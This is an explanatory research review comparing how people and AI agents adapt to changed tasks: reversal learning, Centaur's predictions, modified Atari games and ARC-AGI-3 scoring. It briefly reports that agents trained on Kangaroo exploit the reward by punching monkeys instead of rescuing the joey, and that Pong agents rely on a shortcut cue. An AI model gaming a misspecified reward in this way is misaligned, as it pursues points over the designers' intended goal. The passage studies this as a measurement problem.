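An unreliable measure can still give a sound group average, so it may be good enough for comparing the typical person with an agent. It is much less useful for finding which people resemble the agent. If perseveration is measured with a reliability of 0.4, a true correlation of 0.5 with a perfectly measured trait will appear as about 0.5 × √0.4 = 0.32. Estimating reliability also takes many people. To estimate the share of variation that comes from differences between people to within 5 percentage points, with 80% confidence, a study typically needed 167 people for behavioural measures and 68 for fitted parameters.

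### Simple strategies that look like planning

Players can earn the same score and recover equally fast in different ways. In the two-step task described earlier, the usual sign of planning is that a player repeats a first choice when a reward follows the usual transition, but switches when it follows a rare one. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated agents that produce this pattern without planning. In their simplified version of the task, the usual transition happens 80% of the time. One room pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these rates swap from block to block.

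One of their agents strengthened any first choice that led to a reward and ignored which room it had reached. It showed the sign of planning because of what it already preferred before the trial. Suppose the blue room is the good one, left usually leads there, and the agent correctly chooses left 75% of the time. Its rewarded trials then divide as follows:

- After a usual transition, the agent had chosen left on 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.48 of all trials and right on 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.04, so 92% of these choices were correct.
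- After a rare transition, it had chosen left on 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.03 and right on 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.04, so only 43% were correct.

Rewards after a usual transition mostly come on trials where the agent pressed the button it already favoured, and it will probably press that button again. Many of the rewards after a rare transition follow presses of the other button, which the agent is less likely to repeat. Adding a term to the analysis for whether the choice was correct removed the false sign of planning from this agent's results and kept about two-thirds of the real sign in a true planner's. The problem is so small in the original two-step task that Akam and colleagues don't think it affects the earlier human studies.

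That correction does not detect an agent with a well-chosen habit. The agent goes left after a reward in the blue room or a miss in the red one, and otherwise goes right. When the good room changes, its choices change at once, although nothing it has stored changes. Checking the effect of earlier trials distinguishes it from a planner, because its next choice depends only on the last trial, while a planner's depends on several.

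An agent that infers which room is currently good and has a fixed response to each answer is even harder to detect. It earned about as much as the planner and passed both of these tests. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart only by fitting models of both strategies to the choices and comparing the fits. A memory-based network trained on thousands of such games could plausibly learn either shortcut, so the usual sign is poor evidence that it plans.

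### Predicting the next choice and playing alone

Good predictions of people's choices can also be misleading. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Centaur by fine-tuning the language model Llama 3.1 70B on over 10 million choices by 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur predicted new people's choices better than specialised cognitive models did in all but one experiment. Its average error score was 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 64% for the person's actual choice, compared with 0.56, or about 57%, for the specialised models.

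Centaur predicted each choice from everything the person had actually done so far. With that information, even a model that only favors repeating the last choice can predict well. Suppose a person switches buttons ten times in 100 trials, and the model always gives a repeat a 90% chance. Its error score is about 0.33, while guessing would score 0.69. When the person switches, the model is wrong once, then predicts the new button because the person has just pressed it. If the model plays alone, it can only repeat its own choices, so it presses one button for about ten trials at a time and then switches by chance, whatever the rewards.

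*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* compares prediction with solo play on an 80/20 reversal task. Centaur predicted a simulated value learner's choices better than Llama did, but over 32 solo runs its own reversal was weak and varied widely, while Llama's looked more like a learner's. In some runs Centaur never left its first favourite, and in others it chose each button about half the time. Because the choices it predicted were simulated, this experiment does not show how well Centaur predicts real people around a reversal. On card sorting, where the data came from people, Centaur playing alone made far more perseverative errors than they had.

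Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play alone, with better results. In a two-option task that allows either one or six free choices, Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. They used an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a chosen margin (here 3 points). This kind of test suits a claim that an agent matches people, because failing to find a difference may only mean that the sample was small. Centaur also explored the less familiar option about as much as people did. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* reports that, on the same task, Centaur failed to explore more when it had more choices left, the effect the task was designed to reveal. The two analyses measured exploration differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

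Researchers also disagree about how much Centaur relies on past choices. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that Centaur beat specialised models even when its input described no task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions for four tasks with an order to always answer "J". Centaur predicted choices less accurately but still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. When given only the list of past choices, it beat them on two.

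Evidence from a wider range of tasks suggests otherwise. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained smaller models on the same data and tested them on 27 experiments. Without instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over chance. When placeholders such as "some points" hid what people had seen and won, the models did worse than chance. The unusual masked text may explain part of that drop, but past choices alone were clearly not enough to predict behaviour on most tasks. They were enough on two sequential tasks that the earlier critics had used, so the concern remains serious for reversal tasks, where people mostly repeat their previous choices.

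Measuring how much a model relies on rewards does not reveal how much people rely on them. In *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, Xie (2026) simulated players whose choices depended only on rewards, apart from some random presses, and fine-tuned a Llama model that predicted those choices well. Xie then swapped each player's record of rewards for another player's. The prediction error of the rule that generated the choices rose by 2.07, but the fine-tuned model's rose by only 0.19. The model's results would therefore wrongly suggest that rewards hardly affected the players' choices.

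### What standard learning models miss

Small learning models, with their learning rates and softmax, are easy to interpret but leave out much of what people do. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, measured this gap using 617,871 choices by 862 people on the drifting four-option task, where each person had their own schedule of payouts. The researchers fitted each model to most of the people and tested it on others.

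| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Best standard learning model | 60.6% |
| Same structure, with any update rule | 60.8% |
| Also takes the other options' values into account | 65.4% |
| Also keeps a separate memory of past rewards and choices | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted recurrent network | 68.3% |

Chance is 25%. Letting the model learn any formula for updating values produced almost no improvement, so a better learning-rate rule would not have helped. The improvement came from context and memory.

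People's choices followed patterns that the standard structure missed. Suppose one option paid 40 points and then 60, while another paid 80 and then 60. A learner that starts at 50 with a learning rate of 0.5 values the first at 52.5 and the second at 62.5, so it prefers the option whose payouts are falling, whereas people preferred rising payouts. People also stayed with one option for 6.9 trials on average, compared with 4.5 for the standard structure with a free update rule, and they more often tried all four options in a row. The model with a separate memory reproduced these patterns much more closely.

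In a comparison with agents, a difference in fitted learning rates may therefore come from something the model leaves out. For example, if the model can't represent a round of checks, a person who regularly checks all four options will appear noisy or uncertain in the fit. Eckstein and colleagues fitted one model to everyone, so some of the network's advantage could come from differences between people. Their further analyses suggest that these differences don't explain the main result.

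### Checking a claim about strategy

A claim that people and an agent adapt in the same way should pass several checks, some of them before anyone plays:

1. Simulate each plausible strategy on the real schedule of rewards and run the planned analysis on the results. If a habit and a planner produce the same pattern, change the task or the analysis.
2. Fit every candidate model to the data simulated from each one. The model that produced the data should fit it best, and the fitted parameters should be close to the true ones.
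3. Fit the models to the people and to the agent, always including one that only repeats the last choice, and test them on players they have not seen.
4. Let the best models play alone. Compare their choices with the real ones around each reversal, along with the length of runs, the order in which they try options and the spread between players.
5. Split the people into two random halves and compare them in the same way. The difference between the halves shows how close a match the agent could reasonably achieve.

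The second check covers only the strategies on the list. For example, the latent-state agent would have been mistaken for a planner if Akam and colleagues had not included it.

Comparing several patterns of behaviour is better than comparing one. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), the model Qwen3 32B stuck with its goals about as much as people did but completed fewer of them, probably because it made worse choices after abandoning a goal. Measuring only persistence would have made its behaviour look human-like.

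## Altering a familiar game: people and agents on modified Atari

Most published Atari results compare an agent with one person. When DeepMind presented DQN in 2015, it used a professional games tester's average scores as the human level for each game, and researchers still use those scores. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the formula that puts every game on a common scale:

human-normalised score = (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

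A normalised score of 0 matches random play, and a score of 1, often written as 100%, matches the tester. In Pong, two paddles bat a ball back and forth, and the game score is the player's points minus the computer opponent's. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* lists reference scores of −20.7 for random play and 14.6 for the tester. An agent that averages 16.0 therefore has a normalised score of (16.0 + 20.7) / (14.6 + 20.7) = 1.04.

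A point is worth far more on this scale in some games than in others. The tester beat random play by 28.8 points in Breakout and by about 69,500 in Private Eye, so an agent that scores 300 points gets 10.4 on the scale in Breakout and 0.004 in Private Eye. A few games can therefore dominate an agent's mean score.

The tester also scored far below the best human players. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) puts the human world records for 58 games on the same scale. The median record is about 4,400%, compared with a median of 200% for Rainbow, a strong agent of the time.

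Even with a better human reference, this score wouldn't measure adaptation, because researchers normally test an agent on the game it trained on, with the same opponent, layout and speeds. A policy that relies on an incidental detail of that game can score as well as one that would still work if the game changed.

### Changing a game through its memory

*HackAtari* presents software that changes Atari games as they run. Its developers had no source code for the games, so the software overwrites the game's memory. Earlier projects had worked out which memory cells hold the position or colour of each object. In Freeway, the road-crossing game, cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to 0 turns every car black. Cells 33 to 43 control the cars' movement, and setting them all to the same number makes the cars drive in line.

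Some changes take more work. Pong stores the opponent's position in two memory cells, 21 and 50, but the game overwrites cell 50 at the next step, so only a change to cell 21 has an effect. In the Lazy Enemy variant, the opponent stands still after hitting the ball until the player returns it. The software tracks the ball and, while the ball is travelling towards the player, keeps resetting the opponent to the position where it made the hit.

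Making a game easier is a more informative test than making it harder. If an agent scores lower on a harder version, it may have failed to adapt, or the new version may allow fewer points. When all the cars in Freeway stand still, a player who has learned to cross the road safely should do at least as well as before, so a lower score suggests a flaw in what the player learned.

However, a game that is easier for a person isn't always easier for a particular policy. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey while monkeys attack her. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, note that punching monkeys earns more points than rescuing the joey, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. One *HackAtari* variant removes the monkeys and the falling coconuts, which makes the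 climb safe but takes away the agent's main source of points. A score of zero on this variant shows that the agent never learned to climb, but the variant has also changed which behaviour earns points.

### The 2025 experiment

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) tested people and agents on 15 games, each in an original and a modified version. The agents trained on the original for 200 million frames, or about 926 hours of play, and then played both versions without further training. People practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played the modified version for 15 minutes.

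The researchers kept 128 of the 160 people who completed the study, though the main text gives the number as 134. Each person played one game, so either figure means only eight or nine people per game. That is enough to detect a collapse or a very large improvement, but not a modest change.

People scored higher on the variant than on the original in 13 of the 15 games. The agents generally did worse. IMPALA, an algorithm that learns from many copies of a game running at once, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15, though its average normalised score on the variants was still above 1.

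These two results for IMPALA are compatible. An agent whose normalised score falls from 10 to 4 on a game has lost more than half its performance but still has four times the tester's score of 1. The tester never played the variants, so a score above 1 on a variant doesn't mean that the agent plays it better than people do. Testing that requires comparing the agent's score with people's scores on the same variant.

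Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues' poster for the study shows the average fall in normalised score for each type of agent. IMPALA fell by 0.5, and the five other agents that learned from the screen image fell by 1.0 to 1.4. Four agents that received information about objects, such as where each one was, fell by 0.2 to 0.7. This suggests that describing the screen as objects helps, as it did in the Game of Hidden Rules. But the size of the fall also depends on the starting score. An agent that starts at 0.8 can't lose 1.4 without ending up well below random play, so a small fall is only impressive if the agent was playing well before the game was altered.

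The published scores also need checking before reuse. In the study's table, the expert scores for Amidar and Asterix seem to be shifted by one row compared with the standard list. If the calculations used those values, the normalised scores for these two games are wrong. This would not affect the raw scores or the comparison of each player with its own earlier result.

### How Pong agents learned to watch the opponent

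Agents that easily beat the original Pong lose to the lazy opponent. They lose because of shortcut learning, which means relying on a cue that accompanies the right answer during training but isn't what makes it right.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues discovered the shortcut using SCoBots, agents whose decisions people can read. A SCoBot receives a list of objects, calculates relations such as the distance between two of them, and chooses an action with a decision tree. On Pong, the tree chose moves based on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay, so their heights have a correlation above 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable cue.

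To test this explanation, the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The ball moved exactly as before, so an agent that watched the ball would still have had the information it needed. Both the SCoBots and ordinary deep networks dropped to about the level of random play. The lazy opponent also makes the opponent's paddle an unreliable cue, because the paddle stops following the ball while the ball is coming towards the agent.

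Importance maps, a common tool for inspecting networks, had not revealed the problem. They highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's decision, but they don't show how the network uses each object. In Pong, they highlighted both paddles and the ball, which looked like sensible play.

The researchers then removed the opponent from the objects the SCoBots could use. Agents trained this way played well whether or not the opponent was visible. The game therefore contains enough information to play without following the opponent's paddle, but ordinary training does not favor following the ball, because following the paddle earns just as many points.

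The experiment also limits what we can conclude from the object-based agents' smaller drops in performance. The SCoBots received objects rather than pixels but still learned the shortcut until a person removed it, because knowing which things on the screen are objects doesn't tell an agent which of them matter.

### What training on the variant adds

The 2025 comparison does not show whether the agents could have learned the variants at all. The earlier experiment in *HackAtari* helps to answer this because it also trained some agents on the variants from the start. It used PPO, a standard algorithm that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, as REINFORCE does. Training lasted only 10 million frames. The table gives average scores, which for humans come from as few as three people per game.

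| Game and change | Agent, original | Same agent, frozen, on variant | Agent trained on variant | People, original | People, variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |
| Freeway, cars in line | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Freeway, cars all one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
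| Frostbite, ice stands still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Pong, lazy opponent | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |

The frozen agent scored lower on all nine variants than on the original games, while people scored higher on eight. But on Pong, the agent only fell from far above people to about their level, and on Boxing it still beat them after losing nearly all its points. Percentage changes alone would make the agent look much worse than people at both games.

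On seven of the nine variants, an agent trained on the variant itself did about as well as the original agent had on the original game, or better. The algorithm could therefore learn those variants, and the frozen agent scored low on them because of what it had learned. In Pong, the two agents' scores differed by 30.7 points.

In Donkey Kong and Kangaroo, by contrast, even the agents trained on the variants scored nothing, probably because they never reached a reward by trial and error and so had nothing to learn from. People seem to know that they should climb. Training the original agent further would probably not have helped much in these two games, at least with this algorithm and this amount of play.

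None of these results measures how fast a trained agent recovers from a change, because the agents trained on the variants started with random weights. An agent trained on the original game might learn the variant faster, because it can already control its paddle, or more slowly, because it first has to stop following the opponent.

### Why the human improvement is hard to interpret

A frozen agent's score on the variant reflects only skill carried over from the original, while a person's score also reflects what they learned during the 15-minute test. If someone played badly for two minutes, worked out what had changed and then played well for thirteen, their average score would not show the bad start.

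People also always played the variant second, after more practice than they'd had when tested on the original. The Freeway results from the earlier study suggest that practice can matter. People's average score rose from 21.7 to 29.3 when all the cars became the same colour, a change that shouldn't make the road easier to cross. With so few people, chance may explain some of the rise, but practice explains it more plausibly than the colour does.

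Instructions may also have helped people. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues include an example of the screen that people saw before a game, and it names the modification. A person who knows the opponent will stop moving can plan for it before the first point, but the networks had no way to receive such a message.

Practice is unlikely to explain the largest improvements. In the earlier study, people's scores rose about fivefold on Kangaroo and sixfold on Frostbite, although they had already practised both games. People probably took advantage of the missing dangers and the stationary ice. Small improvements, such as those on Pong and Space Invaders, could come entirely from practice or chance.

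The agents' results are much easier to interpret. Their weights didn't change, so neither practice nor fatigue can explain why they scored lower on the variants. The hidden-opponent test also identifies a specific cause in at least one game. The data are strong evidence that these networks' skill depended on details of the original games, and reasonable evidence that people's skill depended on them less. They don't show how many minutes a person needs to adjust, or how many frames an agent needs.

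In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) replicated the result for agents on rebuilt versions of 15 Atari games. They trained PPO agents on the unmodified games and tested them, without further training, on a wider range of modifications. Performance fell on most modifications, and in several games changing only the images was enough for agents that learned from pixels to fail. The researchers did not test people, who can also struggle with such changes, as they did when Dubey and colleagues redrew a platform game with misleading pictures.

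### A fairer design

The easiest improvement, which requires no new players, is to compare scores from the last few minutes on the original game with those from the first minute on the variant, and then plot the scores through the rest of the session. A sudden drop followed by a recovery would show adaptation, while an immediate rise would show that the old skill already suited the new game.

New human players should all practise the original game, and half should then play the variant first in the test. Another group should play the original twice, to measure how much scores rise with practice alone. Some players should get no warning of the change.

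On the agents' side, a researcher should compare three conditions:

1. The trained agent plays the variant with its weights frozen, as in the 2025 study. This measures what carries over.
2. The trained agent continues learning on the variant. This measures recovery.
3. An untrained agent learns the variant from the start. This shows how much the earlier training helped or got in the way.

The number of frames the second agent needs to reach a set score, divided by the number the third needs, gives the same kind of ratio as in the Game of Hidden Rules. A ratio below 1 means that the earlier training helped.

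A 15-minute recovery period gives the agents 54,000 frames of play, or 0.027% of their original training. Most of these algorithms would probably change too little in that time to reveal much, so it is better to let the agents continue until they recover or stop improving, and to mark the 15-minute point on the curve.

Such experiments now take much less time to run. *JAXtari* describes a system that runs thousands of copies of a game on one graphics card, so PPO can train for 100 million steps in less than an hour from pixels and in under 17 minutes from lists of objects. The system also allows changes that can't be made by editing the original game's memory, such as moving the ladders in Kangaroo, whose positions aren't stored there. But the rebuilt games aren't exact copies, and agents trained on the Atari originals can't simply switch to them, so the whole comparison has to run on one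 system.

More freedom to change games also makes it easier to design a poor test. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues warn that some modifications alter the objective, the difficulty or the best policy, and they recommend reporting changes to images, dynamics and rewards separately. Removing Kangaroo's monkeys is a different kind of change from repainting Freeway's cars, so results averaged over both would be hard to interpret.

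### How far the title's claim reaches

The experiment in the 2025 paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* supports a narrower claim than the title makes, that a network trained on one unchanging game can beat a professional tester without learning a skill that still works when the game is simplified. This matters because many people had taken high Atari scores as a sign of general ability.

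The claim doesn't extend to every deep reinforcement-learning agent. Training against only one Pong opponent never penalizes a network for relying on that opponent's paddle, while people come to the game with experience of many games and moving objects. If training included opponents that sometimes stood still, an agent using this shortcut would lose points. *PlayTrain* (2026) describes software that generates variants of familiar games and reports results for agents trained on both the variants and the originals, so researchers can now vary the training as well as the test. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team also used deep reinforcement learning to build a memory-based agent that improved about as fast as people on unfamiliar tasks.

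The result also does not carry over to pretrained models, which can have nearly the opposite weakness. A model trained on text about Kangaroo may correctly identify the aim as reaching the joey, yet act too slowly to get there. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, cites a test on 100 generated minigames in which GPT-6 Astra passed 75% when the game paused while the model computed its moves and 9% in real time. A study of such a model on the modified Atari games would need to run them both with pauses and in real time.

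## Playing unfamiliar games: people and AI models on ARC-AGI-3

Reaction speed doesn't affect the comparison in turn-based games, because nothing on the screen changes until the player acts. The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 such games, in March 2026. Unlike the Atari networks, the people and AI models tested get no practice on a game beforehand. They aren't told the rules or the aim, so they have to find out what the controls do, which shapes matter and how to win.

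### What the games require

The screen is a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, calls for each game to have at least six levels and several mechanics. The opening level is a tutorial that random moves occasionally solve (once in 355 tries on the game ls20). Later levels require players to combine what they learned on earlier ones. That knowledge should stay useful to the end of the game, so the benchmark tests how fast players learn new rules and build on them. Unlike a reversal task, it does not test how fast they give up an old rule.

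The players in Dubey and colleagues' study fetched the key before going to the door because they recognised both objects. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 tried to prevent players from using this kind of prior knowledge. They banned letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". A game may rely only on a few basic expectations that psychologists call core knowledge: objects persist and collide, shapes can be symmetrical or enclose one another, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. The games are named with four-character codes because a descriptive name could reveal the aim.

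The designers also wanted the games to differ from one another, so they checked whether one program could solve two games and be less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar.

These rules do less to limit the influence of general experience with games. A person who has played many puzzle games expects levels, obstacles and a way to win, and a language model's training data includes text about such games. A player may therefore recognise a kind of puzzle, even though the rules make pictures hard to recognise.

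### How a model learns a game without retraining

The models adapt to the games in context, with their parameters fixed. At launch, ARC Prize gave every model the same short prompt, telling it that it was playing a game and should try to win. The model received each screen as text and replied with an action, and its whole reply remained available on the next turn.

A strong model uses the record of play to build a description of the game. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra reduced unfamiliar games to compact sets of logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves. EMPA, the agent with built-in theories, also described its games, but in a language its designers had supplied.

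Some systems keep part of what they learn in files. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests a hypothesis with a short batch of actions, then records which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. It also saves scripts it may need again. These files remain when the model's context fills up and a new one begins. The agent never trains on the test games.

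Agents using older reinforcement-learning methods played differently. StochasticGoose, which won a 2025 preview competition with a score of 12.58% on three hidden games, used a network that learned to predict which actions would change the screen. Such predictions are useful, but they don't identify the goal of a game. The technical report describes both top entries as exploring as many actions as possible in the hope of finding a winning combination by chance.

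### How the Foundation tested people

The Foundation tested non-specialist members of the public in San Francisco three days a week while it was developing the games. According to the technical report, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, though ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the number of people as 458. In a Hacker News comment signed Francois, Chollet wrote that a large fraction of the participants were unemployed or under-employed.

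Each person received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game solved. They had one attempt at each game but could restart the level they were on. After 20 minutes, staff prompted them to finish, and the attempt ended at 30 minutes. The researchers excluded a few people who had rushed through games with little effort.

Every win paid the same and a session was long enough for about nine games, so people had a reason to abandon difficult ones. The median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, compared with 8.1 for successful ones. Many people who failed therefore stopped long before the time limit, and some might have succeeded if they had kept going. In Firestone's terms, the solve rates measure performance under this payment scheme and may understate competence.

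### What "humans can solve 100%" means

ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of about ten people had independently finished every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that every game passed this test, not that any one person could solve them all or that most people could solve a typical one.

ARC Prize has released the human results for the 25 public games. They vary widely, as these six examples show.

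| Game | Attempts | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |

Across all 25 games, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The success rate was above 50% in only six games and below 50% in 15. The private games, which ARC Prize uses to score AI models, are harder by design, so people's success rate was probably lower there.

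The threshold of two people is also easy to pass by luck. If only 10% of the public could solve a game, the chance that at least two people in a group of ten would solve it is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 0.26

With 414 candidates, several such games could have passed. Meeting the threshold shows that untrained people can solve a game, so an AI model's failure can't be due to the game being impossible. It is weak evidence of how an average person would do.

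### The human baseline

For each level, ARC Prize takes the upper median of the action counts of the people who finished it as the baseline. This is the middle count, or the larger of the two middle counts if an even number of people finished. With four finishers, the baseline is the third-lowest count.

The baseline was originally the second-lowest count. ARC Prize changed it in April 2026 after finding a level where an unlucky early choice could make the minimum count unreachable, however well the player did afterwards, which meant that a baseline set by one of the best runs partly rewarded luck. The new baseline was easier to match, but this change and a higher cap on level scores together raised overall scores by only about half a percentage point.

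People who never finished a level don't affect its baseline, so on difficult levels the baseline describes the better players. It can also be based on very few people. Only two people finished sp80, so the baseline for its last level is the higher of their two action counts.

### How the score works

The score for a level is

level score = min(1.15, (human baseline ÷ agent's actions)²)

The table shows the result for a baseline of 10 actions.

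| Agent's actions | Baseline ÷ actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.11 | 115% (123% without the cap) |
| 10 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 12 | 0.83 | 69% |
| 20 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 50 | 0.20 | 4% |

(The equation in the technical report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of up to 132%. The report's text and ARC Prize's announcement both put the maximum at 115%.)

Squaring penalizes wasted actions heavily, so an agent that tries everything until something works scores very low. The cap stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the average, but it also means that finishing in 9 actions scores the same as finishing in 2.

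The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. In a six-level game, the weights add up to 21. An unfinished level scores zero, and the game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels finished.

These rules can put an agent that fails a game ahead of one that solves it. Suppose one agent finishes the first four of six levels in exactly the baseline number of actions and then gets stuck. It scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/21 = 48%. Another finishes all six but uses twice as many actions as the baseline, so it scores 25%. Anyone who wants to know whether an agent can solve the games needs the number of levels finished as well as the score.

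To save money, ARC Prize also stops an agent after five times the baseline number of actions on a level. The technical report calls the effect on scores negligible, since a solution that slow would earn less than 4% for the level. But agents play the levels in order, so an agent stopped on the second of six levels never attempts the last four, which carry 86% of the weight, even if it would have played them well. People had a time limit but no such limit on actions.

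An agent can also score 100% for a game without matching the baseline on every level, although ARC Prize describes 100% as matching or beating it on all of them. Under the current cap, an agent that earns 115% on each of the first five levels of a six-level game can use about a quarter more actions than the baseline on the last level and still score 100%.

### What an average person would score

An average person would score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Most of the shortfall probably comes from unfinished levels. The scoring formula also lowers the average among people who finish. For example, if the baseline is 10 actions and two people use 8 and 12.5, their scores are 115% and 64%, an average of 90%.

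The forum user momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", on the grounds that the metric guarantees high human scores and hides superhuman ones. The complaint is justified as far as the headline goes. The 100% belongs to an imaginary player who finishes every level at the baseline, while the AI scores are actual averages. But the metric doesn't guarantee high scores for real people, as the 48% shows, and replacing 100% with 48% would still have left an enormous gap in March. (The 48% comes from the public games and the AI scores from private ones, so the exact size of that gap is unknown.)

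The cap does hide superhuman performance. That hardly mattered in March, when no model came near the baseline, but now it makes the best models almost impossible to tell apart.

### Whether to count reasoning, time and money

Because only moves in the game count, a model can reason at any length, run tools or simulate thousands of moves in a program it has written without lowering its score. The technical report lists data, time, computation and risk as resources an intelligent system should economise on, but measures only actions. It argues that fewer actions mean less data and less exposure to danger, and that both people and machines take actions.

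This is a sensible measure for claims about how much experience a player needs. By this measure, a model that solves a new game in 30 moves has succeeded, no matter how long it reasoned.

ARC Prize's definition of general intelligence is broader, however. It requires a system to acquire any skill "as efficiently as a human can", and using fewer actions doesn't necessarily save time or computation. A model can match people in actions and still be far more expensive. GPT-6 Astra's best result cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set. A person playing about nine games a session cost $13 to $16 per game, plus $5 for a win.

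A model can use fewer moves and also cost less to run when it reasons more. With the more basic of two harnesses, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort. Reasoning more before each move reduced the number of moves enough to lower the total cost.

Combining actions, time and cost into one score would require a way to convert between them, which nobody has. It makes more sense to keep actions as the main measure and report time and cost separately. ARC Prize's leaderboard already plots score against cost, but the chart would be more useful if it also showed the human cost.

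Incentives make even action counts hard to compare. People earned money for wins, not for short solutions, and their sessions were timed, so it often made sense to press a key and see what happened instead of thinking first. Some people still restarted levels to find a shorter solution. The models weren't told how they would be scored either, but they were under no time pressure. A researcher could measure the effect by paying some people a bonus for using few actions. If their counts fell sharply, part of the models' advantage would come from people's choice to explore by trying things.

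### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%, on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives similar scores for the next versions, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Scores then rose quickly, to 7.78% for GPT-5.6 on 9 July and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

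Since September, ARC Prize has tested leading models with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the conversation when it grows too long. The choice of harness still made a large difference in the competition results announced on 4 December (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

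| Model | Month of 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

(ARC Prize lists the 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the harness. It is presumably the Provider Adapter, since the Standard result was much lower.)

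The models themselves have become much better at learning the games since March. With a common harness and no preserved reasoning, the best score rose from 0.5% to 81.2%, so the harness can't explain the whole rise.

GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median tested person on 96% of levels. This result must come from runs with the Provider Adapter, because a model that efficient would score above 90%, not 62.7%. The median presumably covers only people who finished the level, as the baseline does, so the model beat the typical successful player, not just the typical participant. This is strong evidence that the best models can now learn such games in fewer moves than most people.

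The result doesn't apply to every current model. Several models from October and November scored under 3% on ARC Prize's list, including Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82% and Meta's Muse Spark Open at 0.42%. ARC Prize also stated that it was not claiming GPT-6 Astra was artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

Scores were lower in the Kaggle competition, where systems run on limited hardware without internet access. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. Frieder's system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, running a compressed open model on one graphics card for nine hours. Both scores are far higher than those of every commercial model tested in July, but the Kaggle teams built their systems for this benchmark, and the commercial models played different private games.

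### Which harness makes a fair comparison

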